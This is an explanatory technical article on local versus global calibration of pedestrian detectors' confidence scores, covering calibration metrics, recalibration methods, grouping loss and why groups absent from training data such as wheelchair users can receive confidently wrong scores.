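# Local and Global Calibration in Pedestrian Detection: Confidence for Groups Missing from the Data

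## What does a pedestrian detector's confidence score mean?

Pedestrian detection is the task of locating people in camera images. Driver-assistance systems and self-driving vehicles use it to brake for people on the road or steer around them. Most modern pedestrian detectors are neural networks trained on images in which annotators have drawn a box around each person. Given a new image, the detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Engineers read this score as the probability that the box contains a pedestrian.

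A pedestrian detector is globally calibrated if about 80% of all the boxes it scores at 0.8 contain a pedestrian, and likewise for every other score. This count pools everyone on the road, so if wheelchair users appear in very few of the images, their scores can be badly wrong while the pooled figures stay close to perfect. Local calibration is the stricter requirement that scores match outcomes within each subgroup of people, or within each neighbourhood of similar images.

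### From camera image to reported boxes

For many positions in a frame from a car's front camera, the network computes a score for the presence of an object and the coordinates of a box around it. Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, describe this as the typical design. It produces far more candidate boxes than there are people, because neighbouring positions respond to the same pedestrian. Non-maximum suppression removes most of the duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the boxes that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box still left. The software then discards every box that scores below the operating threshold. The vehicle's planning software receives only the remaining boxes, which are called the reported boxes.

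Detection transformers, a newer family of detectors, output a fixed number of candidate boxes per image, 300 in one variant and 900 in another. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024) found that training pushes one box per object towards a calibrated score and the other boxes on that object towards zero, even when they fit it well. A low score on a box around a person can therefore mean either that the person is hard to make out or that the box is a duplicate, and nothing at run time shows which.

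Where to put the threshold depends on how bad a missed person is compared with a false alarm. Suppose engineers would accept λ false alarms to avoid one miss, and a box has probability *p* of containing a pedestrian. Dropping the box costs λ*p* on average and keeping it costs 1 − *p*, so keeping it is cheaper whenever

$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

With λ = 9, the threshold is 0.1. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) build a decision rule of this form for road scenes in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*. The rule depends on *p* being accurate. If the boxes around some kind of pedestrian get scores of 0.05, the rule discards them even if nine in ten are correct.

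### Correct boxes, false alarms and misses

To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with the annotators' boxes. The usual measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}(b,g)=\frac{\text{area}(b\cap g)}{\text{area}(b\cup g)}.$$

It runs from 0 for boxes that do not touch to 1 for identical boxes. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of pedestrian detectors, uses a common matching procedure. It goes through the boxes from the highest score down and pairs each with the annotated person it overlaps most, provided the IoU is at least 0.5. A paired box is correct. A box without a partner is a false alarm, and so is a second box on a person who already has one. An annotated person without a box is a miss. The miss rate at a given threshold is

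$$\text{miss rate}=\frac{\text{missed people}}{\text{detected people}+\text{missed people}},$$

and researchers can compute it for one subgroup at a time, which is how they find groups of pedestrians that detectors miss unusually often.

The 0.5 cut is a convention, and it is stricter for small figures. If a person fills a box of 32 by 96 pixels, shifting the box two pixels sideways and one pixel down still leaves an IoU of about 0.87. For a distant person of 4 by 12 pixels, the same shift lowers the IoU to 0.30, and the evaluation records a false alarm and a miss although the box is on the person. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, examined such cases in infrared images taken from drones. Of the boxes that fell short of 0.5 with no other person nearby to confuse the match, 83.8% counted as correct under a measure based on distance instead of overlap. Any statement that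 "80% of these boxes are correct" therefore depends on a convention like this.

The score's meaning also depends on the annotators. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reviewed images from four standard datasets, including all 500 validation images from Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset. It found more objects missing from the original labels than from its corrected ones. If both the annotator and the detector miss a pedestrian, that pedestrian is left out of every count.

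### Measuring calibration

Leave boxes aside for a moment and consider a plain classifier that looks at image crops and gives each one a score *S* for containing a pedestrian. Write *Y* = 1 if it does. Global calibration means

$$P(Y=1\mid S=s)=s \quad\text{for every score } s.$$

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to distinguish pedestrians from other objects. In an overview of calibration, the German organisation appliedAI points out that a classifier can achieve calibration by giving every input the same score, equal to the share of positives in the population.

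Exact scores rarely repeat often enough to check one by one, so researchers sort the cases into score bins. A reliability diagram plots the average score in each bin against the observed frequency of positives, and perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. For *B* bins with $n_b$ cases each, out of *N* in total,

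$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{observed frequency}_b-\text{average score}_b\bigr|.$$

Here is an invented example with 1,000 crops and three bins.

| Score bin | Cases | Average score | Cases with a pedestrian | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 500 | 0.10 | 40 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 200 | 0.50 | 80 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 300 | 0.90 | 264 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

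The ECE is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.036, so the scores are off by 3.6 percentage points on average. Because of the weights, a bin with few cases can lie far from the diagonal and barely change the ECE, as appliedAI notes.

For a detector the formula needs one change. A classifier's accuracy includes its correct rejections, but a detector's output does not list the places where it rightly found nothing. Küppers, Haselhoff and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence Calibration for Object Detection and Segmentation*, explain that one would need to know every candidate position inside the model to compute accuracy. They use precision instead, the share of reported boxes that are correct. With $D$ for the set of reported boxes and $D_b$ for those in bin *b*, the detection expected calibration error is

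$$\text{D-ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{|D_b|}{|D|}\,\bigl|\text{precision}_b-\text{average score}_b\bigr|.$$

Küppers and colleagues bin detections by the position and size of the box as well as by score, which is a first step towards measuring calibration locally. Most published figures are based on bins of score alone.

Some researchers want the score to reflect how well the box fits as well as whether a person is there. They measure this with a localisation-aware ECE, which compares the score with precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes. Adjusting the scores for one aim can make them worse for the other. *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, a 2024 study by Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues from the self-driving company Five AI, reports an experiment on a dataset of everyday objects in which adjusting the scores to match precision cut the D-ECE from 12.8 points to 0.9 but raised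 the localisation-aware error from 13.2 to 16.3. A score of 0.6 may therefore mean a 60% chance of a pedestrian or a box that fits only moderately well, depending on how the engineers tuned it. From here on, "confidence score" means the probability that a pedestrian is there.

### Recalibration

Engineers have three standard methods for correcting a trained detector's miscalibrated scores. All three use held-out labelled data and leave the network unchanged.

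- Temperature scaling converts the score to log-odds, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), divides by a single learned number *T*, and converts back. With *T* = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75.
- Histogram binning replaces every score in a bin with the frequency observed in that bin. In the table above, all scores in the middle bin would become 0.40.
- Isotonic regression fits a curve from old scores to observed outcomes, on the sole condition that the curve never goes down.

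*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made temperature scaling popular by showing that it works well on most image and document classification datasets, but it helps detectors less. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by *T*, which leaves a yes-or-no score of 0.5 unchanged whatever the value of *T*, so it cannot correct a bin like the middle one in the table. Platt scaling, an older method, can correct such a bin because it shifts the log-odds as well as stretching them. On Cityscapes, Kuzucu and colleagues measured a gap between score and IoU of 20.3 points before any correction. The gap was 20.9 points after temperature scaling, 9.6 after Platt scaling and 9.0 after isotonic regression. Part of the improvement from Platt scaling and isotonic regression came from fitting a separate correction for each object class.

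All of these methods use only a pedestrian box's score, so two boxes that both score 0.7 get the same adjusted score, regardless of who is in them. appliedAI adds the corollary that once the scores are calibrated, no further function of the scores alone can improve them.

### The person without a box

The same table can also represent a detector's output. The 1,000 cases are then candidate boxes, 384 of them correct, in images that contain 400 pedestrians. The other 16 pedestrians have no matching candidate. Raising the operating threshold has the following effect.

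| Threshold | Reported boxes | D-ECE | Missed people | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 0.036 | 16 | 4% |
| 1/3 | 500 | 0.052 | 56 | 14% |
| 2/3 | 300 | 0.020 | 136 | 34% |

The highest threshold gives the best calibration figure but misses a third of the pedestrians. D-ECE averages only over reported boxes, so it leaves out the people the detector missed.

Real detectors behave the same way. Park and colleagues moved the threshold from 0 to 1 on four detection transformers and found the lowest calibration errors at thresholds close to 1, where almost no boxes remain. Other researchers handle the problem by reporting misses separately. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026), for instance, computes an error probability for each predicted box, which excludes missed objects, and then gives the number of misses. On the road, a detector's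 misses can't be counted this way because, in the words of Taylor and colleagues, "a miss leaves no trace at run time".

The scores on the boxes also provide little information about whether the space between them is empty. Riedlinger and colleagues converted the internal scores of two well-known detectors into probabilities that a patch of street was free of objects, and obtained an ECE of 0.99, where the maximum is 1. Such a large error is unsurprising because nobody had trained those detectors to estimate this probability. A model that the researchers trained to estimate the density of objects across the whole image had errors of 0.07 to 0.11 on patches of the same size, but it was somewhat less accurate at ordinary detection.

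### Which boxes should count?

Kuzucu and colleagues argue that researchers should judge calibration on the boxes a deployed system would use, which are those scoring above its operating threshold. Most studies instead computed D-ECE on boxes with scores above 0.30 and accuracy on the 100 highest-scoring boxes per image. The two figures therefore described different sets of boxes, and neither set was necessarily the one a vehicle would act on. The fixed 0.30 threshold also distorted comparisons between methods. Cal-DETR, a detector with calibration built into its training, performed best at 0.30, but plain temperature scaling beat it at every other threshold.

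To address this, they choose a threshold for each detector on validation data, using an error measure that penalises false alarms, misses and badly placed boxes together, and then report calibration and accuracy at that threshold. At its threshold, Co-DETR, one of the strongest detectors they tested, finds 77.3% of the objects, 89.9% of its reported boxes are correct, and its score differs from the IoU by 19.3 points on average. A calibration figure alone would not show that it misses the other 22.7% of objects.

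The held-out data mattered as much as the threshold. Kuzucu and colleagues found that D-ECE fell from 12.8 points to 1.3 when they fitted isotonic regression on images from the same source as the test images, but rose to 14.2 when they fitted it on a different dataset of similar objects.

Practice has only partly changed since then. D-ECE is still common. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (Campi, Tondo and colleagues, 2026) uses it, and *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) reports it for three-dimensional detection in driving scenes. *Choosing Supervised Post-Processing for Frozen Person Detectors* (2026) follows the newer approach and evaluates the complete thresholded output. Park and colleagues' object-level calibration error averages over annotated objects rather than detections, with a penalty of 1 for each object that no box overlaps. On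 Cal-DETR, this error is lowest at a threshold near 0.3, which is far more usable than the threshold that minimises D-ECE. However, the measure leaves out false alarms on empty stretches of road because they overlap no annotated object.

Taylor and colleagues use labelled images to choose a confidence threshold that keeps the expected share of missed objects within 20%. With a single threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand kept the miss rate within the limit in every condition, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. With a threshold set on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects after dark, and bringing the miss rate back within the limit resulted in 43 to 117 false alarms per image. The method requires labelled images from each condition, and the vehicle has to recognise at run time which condition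 it is in.

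## How can scores be right on average and wrong for one group?

A detector's scores can be far too low for a small group and still be accurate on average over all traffic. This can happen because errors in the other direction cancel the group's error, or because the group is too small to move the average. An invented example shows both cases.

### Ten thousand regions with the same score

Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.10 to 10,000 candidate regions, each a rectangular piece of a street image, and 1,000 of them contain a person. The observed frequency is 10%, so this bin is on the diagonal of the reliability diagram and adds nothing to the ECE. We can then sort the same regions by whether they show a wheeled frame, such as the seat and large rear wheels of a wheelchair.

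| Regions scored 0.10 | Number | People | Observed frequency | Error of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled frame visible | 200 | 160 | 80% | 70 points too low |
| No wheeled frame visible | 9,800 | 840 | 8.6% | 1.4 points too high |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | none |

A score of 0.10 predicts 20 people among the 200 wheeled regions and 980 among the rest. The actual numbers are 160 and 840, so the two errors cancel and the predicted total of 1,000 is correct.

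At a threshold of 0.3, the software discards all 10,000 regions, and the vehicle's planner receives no box for any of the 160 people with a wheeled frame. A detector that scored the wheeled regions at 0.80 and the rest at 0.086 would report the 200 wheeled regions and find those 160 people, with 40 false alarms. Keeping the original scores and lowering the threshold to 0.1 would also find them, but it would report the other 9,800 regions too and raise the number of false alarms to 9,000. An evaluation restricted to reported boxes would not reveal the problem because it would leave out the whole bin.

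*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) describes the same kind of cancellation in language models. A model can be overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about the capitals of US states, yet perfectly calibrated when the two are combined.

Vashistha and Farahi (2025), in *I-trustworthy Models*, used data from the 2019 American Housing Survey to compare two models that predict whether a household owns its home. They used each model's predicted probabilities to estimate the average age of homeowners. The model with higher accuracy and lower ECE got the average age wrong, while the other model's estimate was unbiased. This can happen if, for example, a model's probabilities are too high for older households and too low for younger ones.

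### Small groups barely move the average

The group's error can stay hidden even without any cancellation. Suppose the score of 0.10 were exactly right for the 9,800 other regions, so that 980 of them contained people. Adding the 160 gives 1,140 people in 10,000 regions, or 11.4%. A 70-point error in 2% of the regions has moved the bin by only 1.4 points. In general,

$$\text{gap of the bin}=\sum_g w_g\times\text{gap of group } g,$$

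where $w_g$ is the group's share of the regions in the bin and the gaps carry their signs. The ECE's weights then dilute the error again. If this bin held a tenth of all cases, it would add 0.14 points.

Shifts this small are also hard to tell from chance. In a bin of *n* regions with a true rate of 10%, the observed frequency has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.1\times0.9/n}$. In the table, the group's error stays at 70 points as the group becomes rarer.

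| Group's share of the bin | Shift of the bin | Regions needed for the shift to reach two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 points | about 20 |
| 2% | 1.4 points | about 1,800 |
| 0.2% | 0.14 points | about 180,000 |
| 0.02% | 0.014 points | about 18 million |

Each time the group becomes ten times rarer, the bin needs a hundred times as many regions to reveal the error. Checking the group separately takes far fewer regions, but it requires knowing which group to check. Among 20 wheeled regions, a score of 0.10 predicts two people, but at the example's rate there would be 16.

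### Which groups can have a calibration error?

Although the concern is wheelchair users, the regions are sorted by whether they show a wheeled frame, because every region in the group "real wheelchair users" contains a person by definition. The observed frequency in that group is always 100%, so any score below 1 counts as too low. An ideal detector might give 0.80 to all 200 wheeled regions because nothing in the images separates them further. Sorting these regions by whether they contain a person would make the detector look 20 points underconfident on the 160 that do and 80 points overconfident on the 40 that don't.

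A useful group must therefore depend only on what is visible before anyone knows the label. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* defines a group as a function *g* of the input, with *g*(*x*) = 1 for members and 0 for everything else. Under this definition, the wheeled-frame group includes empty wheelchairs and parked pushchairs as well as wheelchair users. The group must include these look-alikes because their number determines how high the score should be.

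The features that define a group need not be inputs to the model. In an example from Vashistha and Farahi, a model estimates the probability of breast cancer from scans, and an auditor checks its estimates by patients' age and race. The auditor can do this because every patient has an age, with or without cancer, whereas a piece of a street image has an age only if it shows a person. If annotators record age or wheelchair use only for the people they have boxed, researchers can compute a miss rate for each group, because that rate involves only real people. Calibration also depends on false detections, so they cannot compute it for a group unless someone labels the look-alikes too.

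A group also has no single correct width. Of the regions that contain any kind of wheel, 30% might be people, compared with 80% of those with a wheeled frame and close to 100% of those that also show feet on a footrest. Each figure is a correct frequency for its group, and one region can belong to all three. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) applies it to classifiers: the probability for one exact input generally can't be determined, so people reason about the input as a member of a group, and they can define that group in many ways. Ordinary calibration uses the group of all inputs with the same score.

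### True probability, score and calibrated score

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, keep three quantities apart. For a region *X* with label *Y* (1 for a person, 0 otherwise), they are:

- the true probability *Q* = *P*(*Y* = 1 | *X*), which is how often a region that looks exactly like this one contains a person;
- the score *S* = *f*(*X*), which is what the model outputs;
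- the calibrated score *C* = *P*(*Y* = 1 | *S*), which is the average of *Q* over all regions with the same score.

Global calibration means that *S* equals *C*. *Q* can still differ from both by any amount, as long as the differences average to zero. In the example, *S* and *C* are both 0.10. If we treat the regions within each group as alike, *Q* is 0.80 for the wheeled regions and 0.086 for the others.

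People often confuse calibrated scores (*C*) with true probabilities (*Q*). Perez-Lebel and colleagues collected passages from well-regarded textbooks and papers that state or imply that the two are the same.

High accuracy does not rule out wrong scores for a group either. Suppose a classifier gives 0.7 to two equally large groups whose true probabilities are 0.55 and 0.85. It is calibrated because those probabilities average 0.7, and with a threshold of 0.5 it makes the best possible decision in every case, yet its score is off by 15 percentage points for everyone. Perez-Lebel and colleagues built classifiers of this kind whose scores were wrong almost everywhere.

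### Splitting the error into three parts

Statisticians grade probabilities with proper scores, which give the best expected result to a forecaster who reports the true probability. One is the Brier score, the average of (*S* − *Y*)², where lower is better. If a region's true probability is *q* and the model outputs *s*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *s*)² + (1 − *q*)*s*², which is smallest at *s* = *q*.

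The expected Brier score splits into three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}[(S-Y)^2]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(Q-Y)^2]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}.$$

The split comes from writing *S* − *Y* as (*S* − *C*) + (*C* − *Q*) + (*Q* − *Y*) and squaring. The two cross terms that contain *Q* − *Y* average to zero because, for a given image, *Q* − *Y* averages to zero and the other two differences are fixed. The third averages to zero because, for a given score, *C* − *Q* averages to zero and *S* − *C* is fixed. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) credits this three-part split, which also holds for other proper scoring rules, to Kull and Flach (2015).

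A reliability diagram shows only the calibration loss. The grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same score. The irreducible loss remains even for a perfect model, because images that look the same can have different labels. It is irreducible only for the given images, and a sharper camera could lower it.

For the 10,000 regions the calibration loss is zero. The grouping loss is

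$$0.02\times(0.80-0.10)^2+0.98\times(0.0857-0.10)^2=0.0098+0.0002=0.010.$$

The irreducible loss is 0.02 × 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.0857 × 0.9143 = 0.080. The total of 0.090 matches a direct count, in which 1,000 people contribute 0.81 each and 9,000 other regions contribute 0.01 each. Some papers sum the Brier score over both classes, "person" and "no person", which doubles these losses.

Almost all of the grouping loss comes from the 200 wheeled regions. Squaring gives their large error more weight than it has in the ECE, but the loss is still an average, so a group ten times rarer would contribute only about 0.001.

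### What grouping loss costs at the threshold

The size of the grouping loss does not determine the harm. Suppose that half of the 10,000 regions had a true probability of 0.20 and the other half had zero. The average would again be 0.10 and the grouping loss 0.010. But with a threshold of 0.3, discarding every region would be the right decision even if the true probabilities were known.

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, worked out how much a given grouping loss can cost. They compare decisions based on calibrated scores with decisions based on the true probabilities, and call the difference in average cost the regret. Let a false alarm cost 1 and a miss cost λ, as in the threshold rule 1/(1 + λ). For a bin with calibrated score *c* below the threshold *t*, and with grouping loss *v*, the regret *R* per region satisfies

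$$(1+\lambda)\,\max\{0,\;v-c(t-c)\}\;\le\;R\;\le\;\frac{1+\lambda}{2}\left(\sqrt{v+(t-c)^2}-(t-c)\right).$$

A threshold of 0.3 corresponds to λ = 7/3, so three misses count as much as seven false alarms. With *c* = 0.10 and *v* = 0.010, the lower bound is zero and the upper bound is 0.039 per region, or 393 false alarms over the whole bin. In the wheelchair example, reporting the wheeled regions would avoid 160 misses, equivalent to 373 false alarms, and cause 40 false alarms, so the actual figure is 333. The example is therefore close to the upper bound for this much grouping loss, while the arrangement with 0.20 and zero is at the lower bound.

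The 2025 paper also proves that no decision rule based on the score alone can do better than applying the right threshold to calibrated scores, so further gains require information about the input. The experiments used six pretrained language models and 14 datasets for detecting hate speech. Isotonic regression improved decisions more than the other recalibration methods, which were often more complex, and retraining the model's last layer on the new data improved them further. An estimate of the regret from grouping loss explained about half of the variation in the extra gain from methods that go beyond recalibration, while the ECE, the Brier score and other standard measures explained at most a tenth.

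### Measuring grouping loss in vision models

We know the true probabilities in the invented example, but a real image usually comes with a single label, so nobody can observe *Q* directly. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore compute a lower bound on the grouping loss in their 2022 paper. They divide the images in a score bin into regions of feature space, which are sets of images that the network represents similarly. They then compare how often predictions are correct in each set. The variance between sets is only part of the grouping loss because it leaves out any variance within a set.

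The wheeled regions show why this is only a lower bound. Suppose that 150 of the 200 show feet on a footrest and all 150 contain people, while only 10 of the other 50 do. The true grouping loss is then 0.0124. Dividing by wheeled frame alone captures 0.010 of it, and dividing by left and right halves of the street might capture none.

A decision tree, which splits the data by one feature at a time, chooses the sets using half of the images, and the researchers measure the frequencies on the other half. They also correct for two effects that would inflate the estimate. Small sets differ by chance even when their true rates are equal, and a bin that merges scores from 0.60 to 0.67 contains some real variation that the scores already reflect.

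They tested 15 vision models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, along with larger versions of most of them. One test used new, ordinary photographs. Another used ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos, origami figures and other renditions of 200 of the classes. A prediction counted as positive if the model's top class was correct. The table gives results for four of the models, before and after isotonic regression.

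| Model | Calibration loss on ImageNet-R, before → after | Grouping loss on ImageNet-R (at least), before → after | Grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet (at least), before |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Large | 0.029 → 0.000 | 0.055 → 0.060 | 0.002 |
| ViT L-16 | 0.096 → 0.000 | 0.044 → 0.043 | 0.001 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 0.017 → 0.000 | 0.036 → 0.039 | 0.002 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.057 → 0.000 | 0.010 → 0.009 | 0.000 |

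Isotonic regression removed the calibration loss but left the grouping loss about the same. For ConvNeXt Large, the grouping loss was at least 0.060. Its square root is the typical distance between the true probability and the calibrated score, so that distance was at least 24 percentage points. At the same score, the models tended to be right more often on sketches than on tattoos or embroidery.

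The researchers also tested the models on ordinary photographs with heavy artificial snow. ConvNeXt Large was almost perfectly calibrated on these without any correction, with a calibration loss of 0.002, but it had a grouping loss of at least 0.030, which a reliability diagram would not have shown.

On ordinary ImageNet the researchers found little or no grouping loss, and concluded that it is greater when the images differ from the training data. This is good evidence about large groups but much weaker evidence about rare ones, because a group that made up 0.2% of the images and had a 70-point error would add only 0.001 to the grouping loss, which is within the range of the values in the last column. The researchers also aimed for about 30 images per set, so a group with fewer images than that in a bin would probably share a set with other groups.

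### Why recalibration leaves it in place

The standard recalibration methods use only the score, so a map that raised 0.10 to 0.80 for the 200 wheeled regions would also raise it for the other 9,800.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove the general result. If *S*′ is the new score, then

$$\text{grouping loss}(S')=\text{grouping loss}(S)+\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(C\mid S')].$$

The added term is never negative, so recalibration cannot reduce the grouping loss. The term is zero, leaving the loss unchanged, when the new scores are perfectly calibrated or when the map keeps different scores different. It is positive, increasing the loss, when the map merges scores that had different observed frequencies.

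*Hidden Heterogeneity* (Wagstaff and Dietterich, 2023) shows how an extra feature can help, using a collection of 60% cats and 40% birds. If no available feature separates the two species, a classifier can do no better than give every animal a 0.6 probability of being a cat. If the data include the number of legs, a method that uses this feature can separate them completely. The equivalent for a pedestrian detector is a correction that uses the image as well as the score.

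### Newer models

The vision models in these tests date from 2022 or earlier, and the newer measurements come mostly from language models. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) found substantial grouping loss in language models, both for groups the researchers defined and for groups a decision tree found.

In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) tested 12 language models on four benchmarks. They estimated *Q* − *S* for each input by averaging the errors on similar inputs, then compared the calibration error in the worst region with the error over all the data. They first checked the method on artificial data with three clusters, shifting the true log-odds by −1, 0 and +1 relative to the score. At a score of 0.5, the true probabilities are therefore 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73. The overall reliability diagram looked nearly perfect,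 but the method's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors.

In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark, a smoothed version of the ECE was at least 0.06 higher in the worst region than overall. Some of the other combinations were about equally overconfident in every region. In several model families, calibration varied more between inputs as model size increased, so using a larger model does not reliably fix the problem. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression improved overall calibration but helped less consistently within regions, and they often made calibration worse where it had been good.

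The worst regions in those 18 cases were large, averaging 41% of the test examples. They show how errors cancel between big groups but are less informative about a group that makes up at most 2% of the data.

In *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking for Skin Cancer*, Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) audited the three best entries in a 2020 melanoma detection competition. They used a statistical test that searches for any subgroup, defined by features such as age and sex, whose predicted risk is off by more than a set tolerance. The models often overestimated risk and had calibration problems on new datasets. One of the two datasets, with 603 images, recorded skin tone on a six-point scale, but it had too few images of the three darkest types to analyse, so the team compared only the two lightest.

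### Finer groups need more data

Dividing the inputs into smaller groups lowers the grouping loss, but each group's frequency is then estimated from fewer cases. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) illustrates this trade-off with a small decision tree. With all cases in one group, the calibration loss was zero and the grouping loss was 0.15. A finer division cut the grouping loss to 0.12 but raised the calibration loss to 0.29, and the total error rose from 0.5 to 0.75.

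Whether splitting off a group makes its scores more accurate depends on how unusual the group is. Suppose engineers have five labelled wheeled regions, and the true rate for such regions is 80%. The frequency they observe will be 60% or lower about one time in four, and its expected squared error is 0.032. Keeping the pooled score of 0.10 would still be far worse, with a squared error of 0.49. For a group with a true rate of 12%, five cases give an expected squared error of 0.021, and the pooled score is much better, at 0.0004. With no labelled wheeled regions, the engineers cannot compute a frequency, and the score for a wheelchair user depends entirely on what the network learned from other images.

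## Why can missing training data produce confident errors?

A network learns only from the images in its training set. If a group such as wheelchair users never appears in them, training doesn't penalise wrong scores for that group, however confident. The network's scores for wheelchair users then depend on its design and on what it learned from other images. Those scores may be right, because wheelchair users have heads and shoulders like everyone else, but they may also be wrong and very close to 0 or 1.

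### Missing from training, calibration or test data

Engineers usually divide their labelled images into training data to train the network, calibration data to correct its scores, and test data to evaluate it. A group can be missing from any of the three.

- **Training data.** The network never learns what members of the group look like.
- **Calibration data.** Recalibration fits the scores to everyone else. Without the 200 wheeled regions in the earlier example, histogram binning would lower the score of 0.10 to 0.086, including for wheelchair users.
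- **Test data.** The evaluation gives the same figures whether the detector finds every wheelchair user or none.

These gaps can occur separately. Engineers might train a network on web photographs that include wheelchair users and then calibrate it on test-drive images that include none. But if all the images come from one collection, a rare group can easily be missing from several parts at once. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) used clear daytime images with 16,784 labelled people for training, 2,451 for validation and 4,242 for testing. If one pedestrian in 2,000 used a wheelchair, the training images would contain about eight wheelchair users on average and the test images about two. The chance of having none would be 29% for the validation images and 12% for the test images.

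A group with eight training examples is rare rather than absent. Those examples have some influence on the network, and adding more would help. But a dataset can contain thousands of people in dark clothing at night, and the images may still not show whether a shape is a person. A score of 0.5 can be correct for such a shape, and more data of the same kind would not change it. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and they call uncertainty from a lack of relevant data epistemic. The confidence score alone does not show which kind is present, because a score of 0.02 can be based on thousands of similar examples or on none.

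### What the training loss leaves open

Networks that separate people from background commonly learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For training regions with labels $y_i$ (1 for a person, 0 otherwise) and scores $s_i$, it is

$$L=-\sum_i\bigl[y_i\ln s_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-s_i)\bigr].$$

The training loss is a sum over training examples only. Two networks that give the same outputs on all of them have the same loss, even if one scores wheelchair users, who are missing from the data, at 0.95 and the other scores them at 0.02.

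An invented detector with a single feature, the height of an object divided by its width, shows how extreme scores can arise. In its training data, people have ratios from 2.5 to 3.5 and background objects have ratios from 1 to 2. Suppose that training produces the logistic curve

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-6(x-2.25)}}.$$

| Object | Height ÷ width | Log-odds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing person, as in training | 3.0 | 4.5 | 0.989 |
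| Background object, as in training | 1.5 | −4.5 | 0.011 |
| Signpost, unlike anything in training | 6.0 | 22.5 | above 0.999999 |
| Person lying in the road, unlike anything in training | 0.3 | −11.7 | 0.000008 |

The two unfamiliar objects get the most extreme scores, and both scores are wrong. A curve that returned to 0.5 outside the range of the training data would fit that data equally well, but a logistic curve cannot reverse direction. Temperature scaling with *T* = 2 halves the log-odds, but the signpost still scores 0.99999 and the person in the road still scores 0.003.

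The signpost causes a false alarm, which engineers can find in the vehicle's logs because the detector reported a box. The confidence score for the person in the road falls below any practical threshold, so the planner receives no detection of that person.

A seated wheelchair user might have a ratio of 1.3 and a score of 0.003. The training data includes examples near that ratio, but all of them are background objects. Real networks combine thousands of features, and the same thing can happen with a feature that responds to wheels if most wheels in the training images belong to carts and parked bicycles.

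### How networks behave far from their training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that many neural networks behave like the logistic curve. Their result covers networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive values unchanged and replace negative values with zero. Before its outputs are converted to probabilities, such a network is a function made of finitely many linear pieces, each covering its own region of the input space.

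Take an input *x* and multiply it by an ever larger number α. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the scaled input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the network's output for each class changes linearly with α. Unless two classes tie for the steepest slope, one class pulls ahead by a growing margin, so for almost every *x*

$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}\;\max_k\frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(\alpha x)}}=1,$$

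where $f_k$ is the output for class *k*. The proof assumes that no region has two classes with identical slopes, which is a very mild condition. Temperature scaling divides the margin by a constant and does not change the limit.

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply directly to camera images, which cannot be infinitely far from the training data because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. In their tests on ordinary images, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, had an average confidence of 0.95 on new photographs of the same kinds. Its average confidence was still 0.80 on house numbers and 0.76 on photographs from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 other classes. A network with no information about the class would give each of the ten classes a confidence of 0.10.

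The researchers then added noise images to the training and penalised high confidence on both these images and slightly altered versions of them. This lowered average confidence on house numbers to 0.26 but left it at 0.76 on CIFAR-100, whose images look more like the training photographs. The CIFAR-100 result is more relevant to wheelchair users, who look much more like other pedestrians than noise does.

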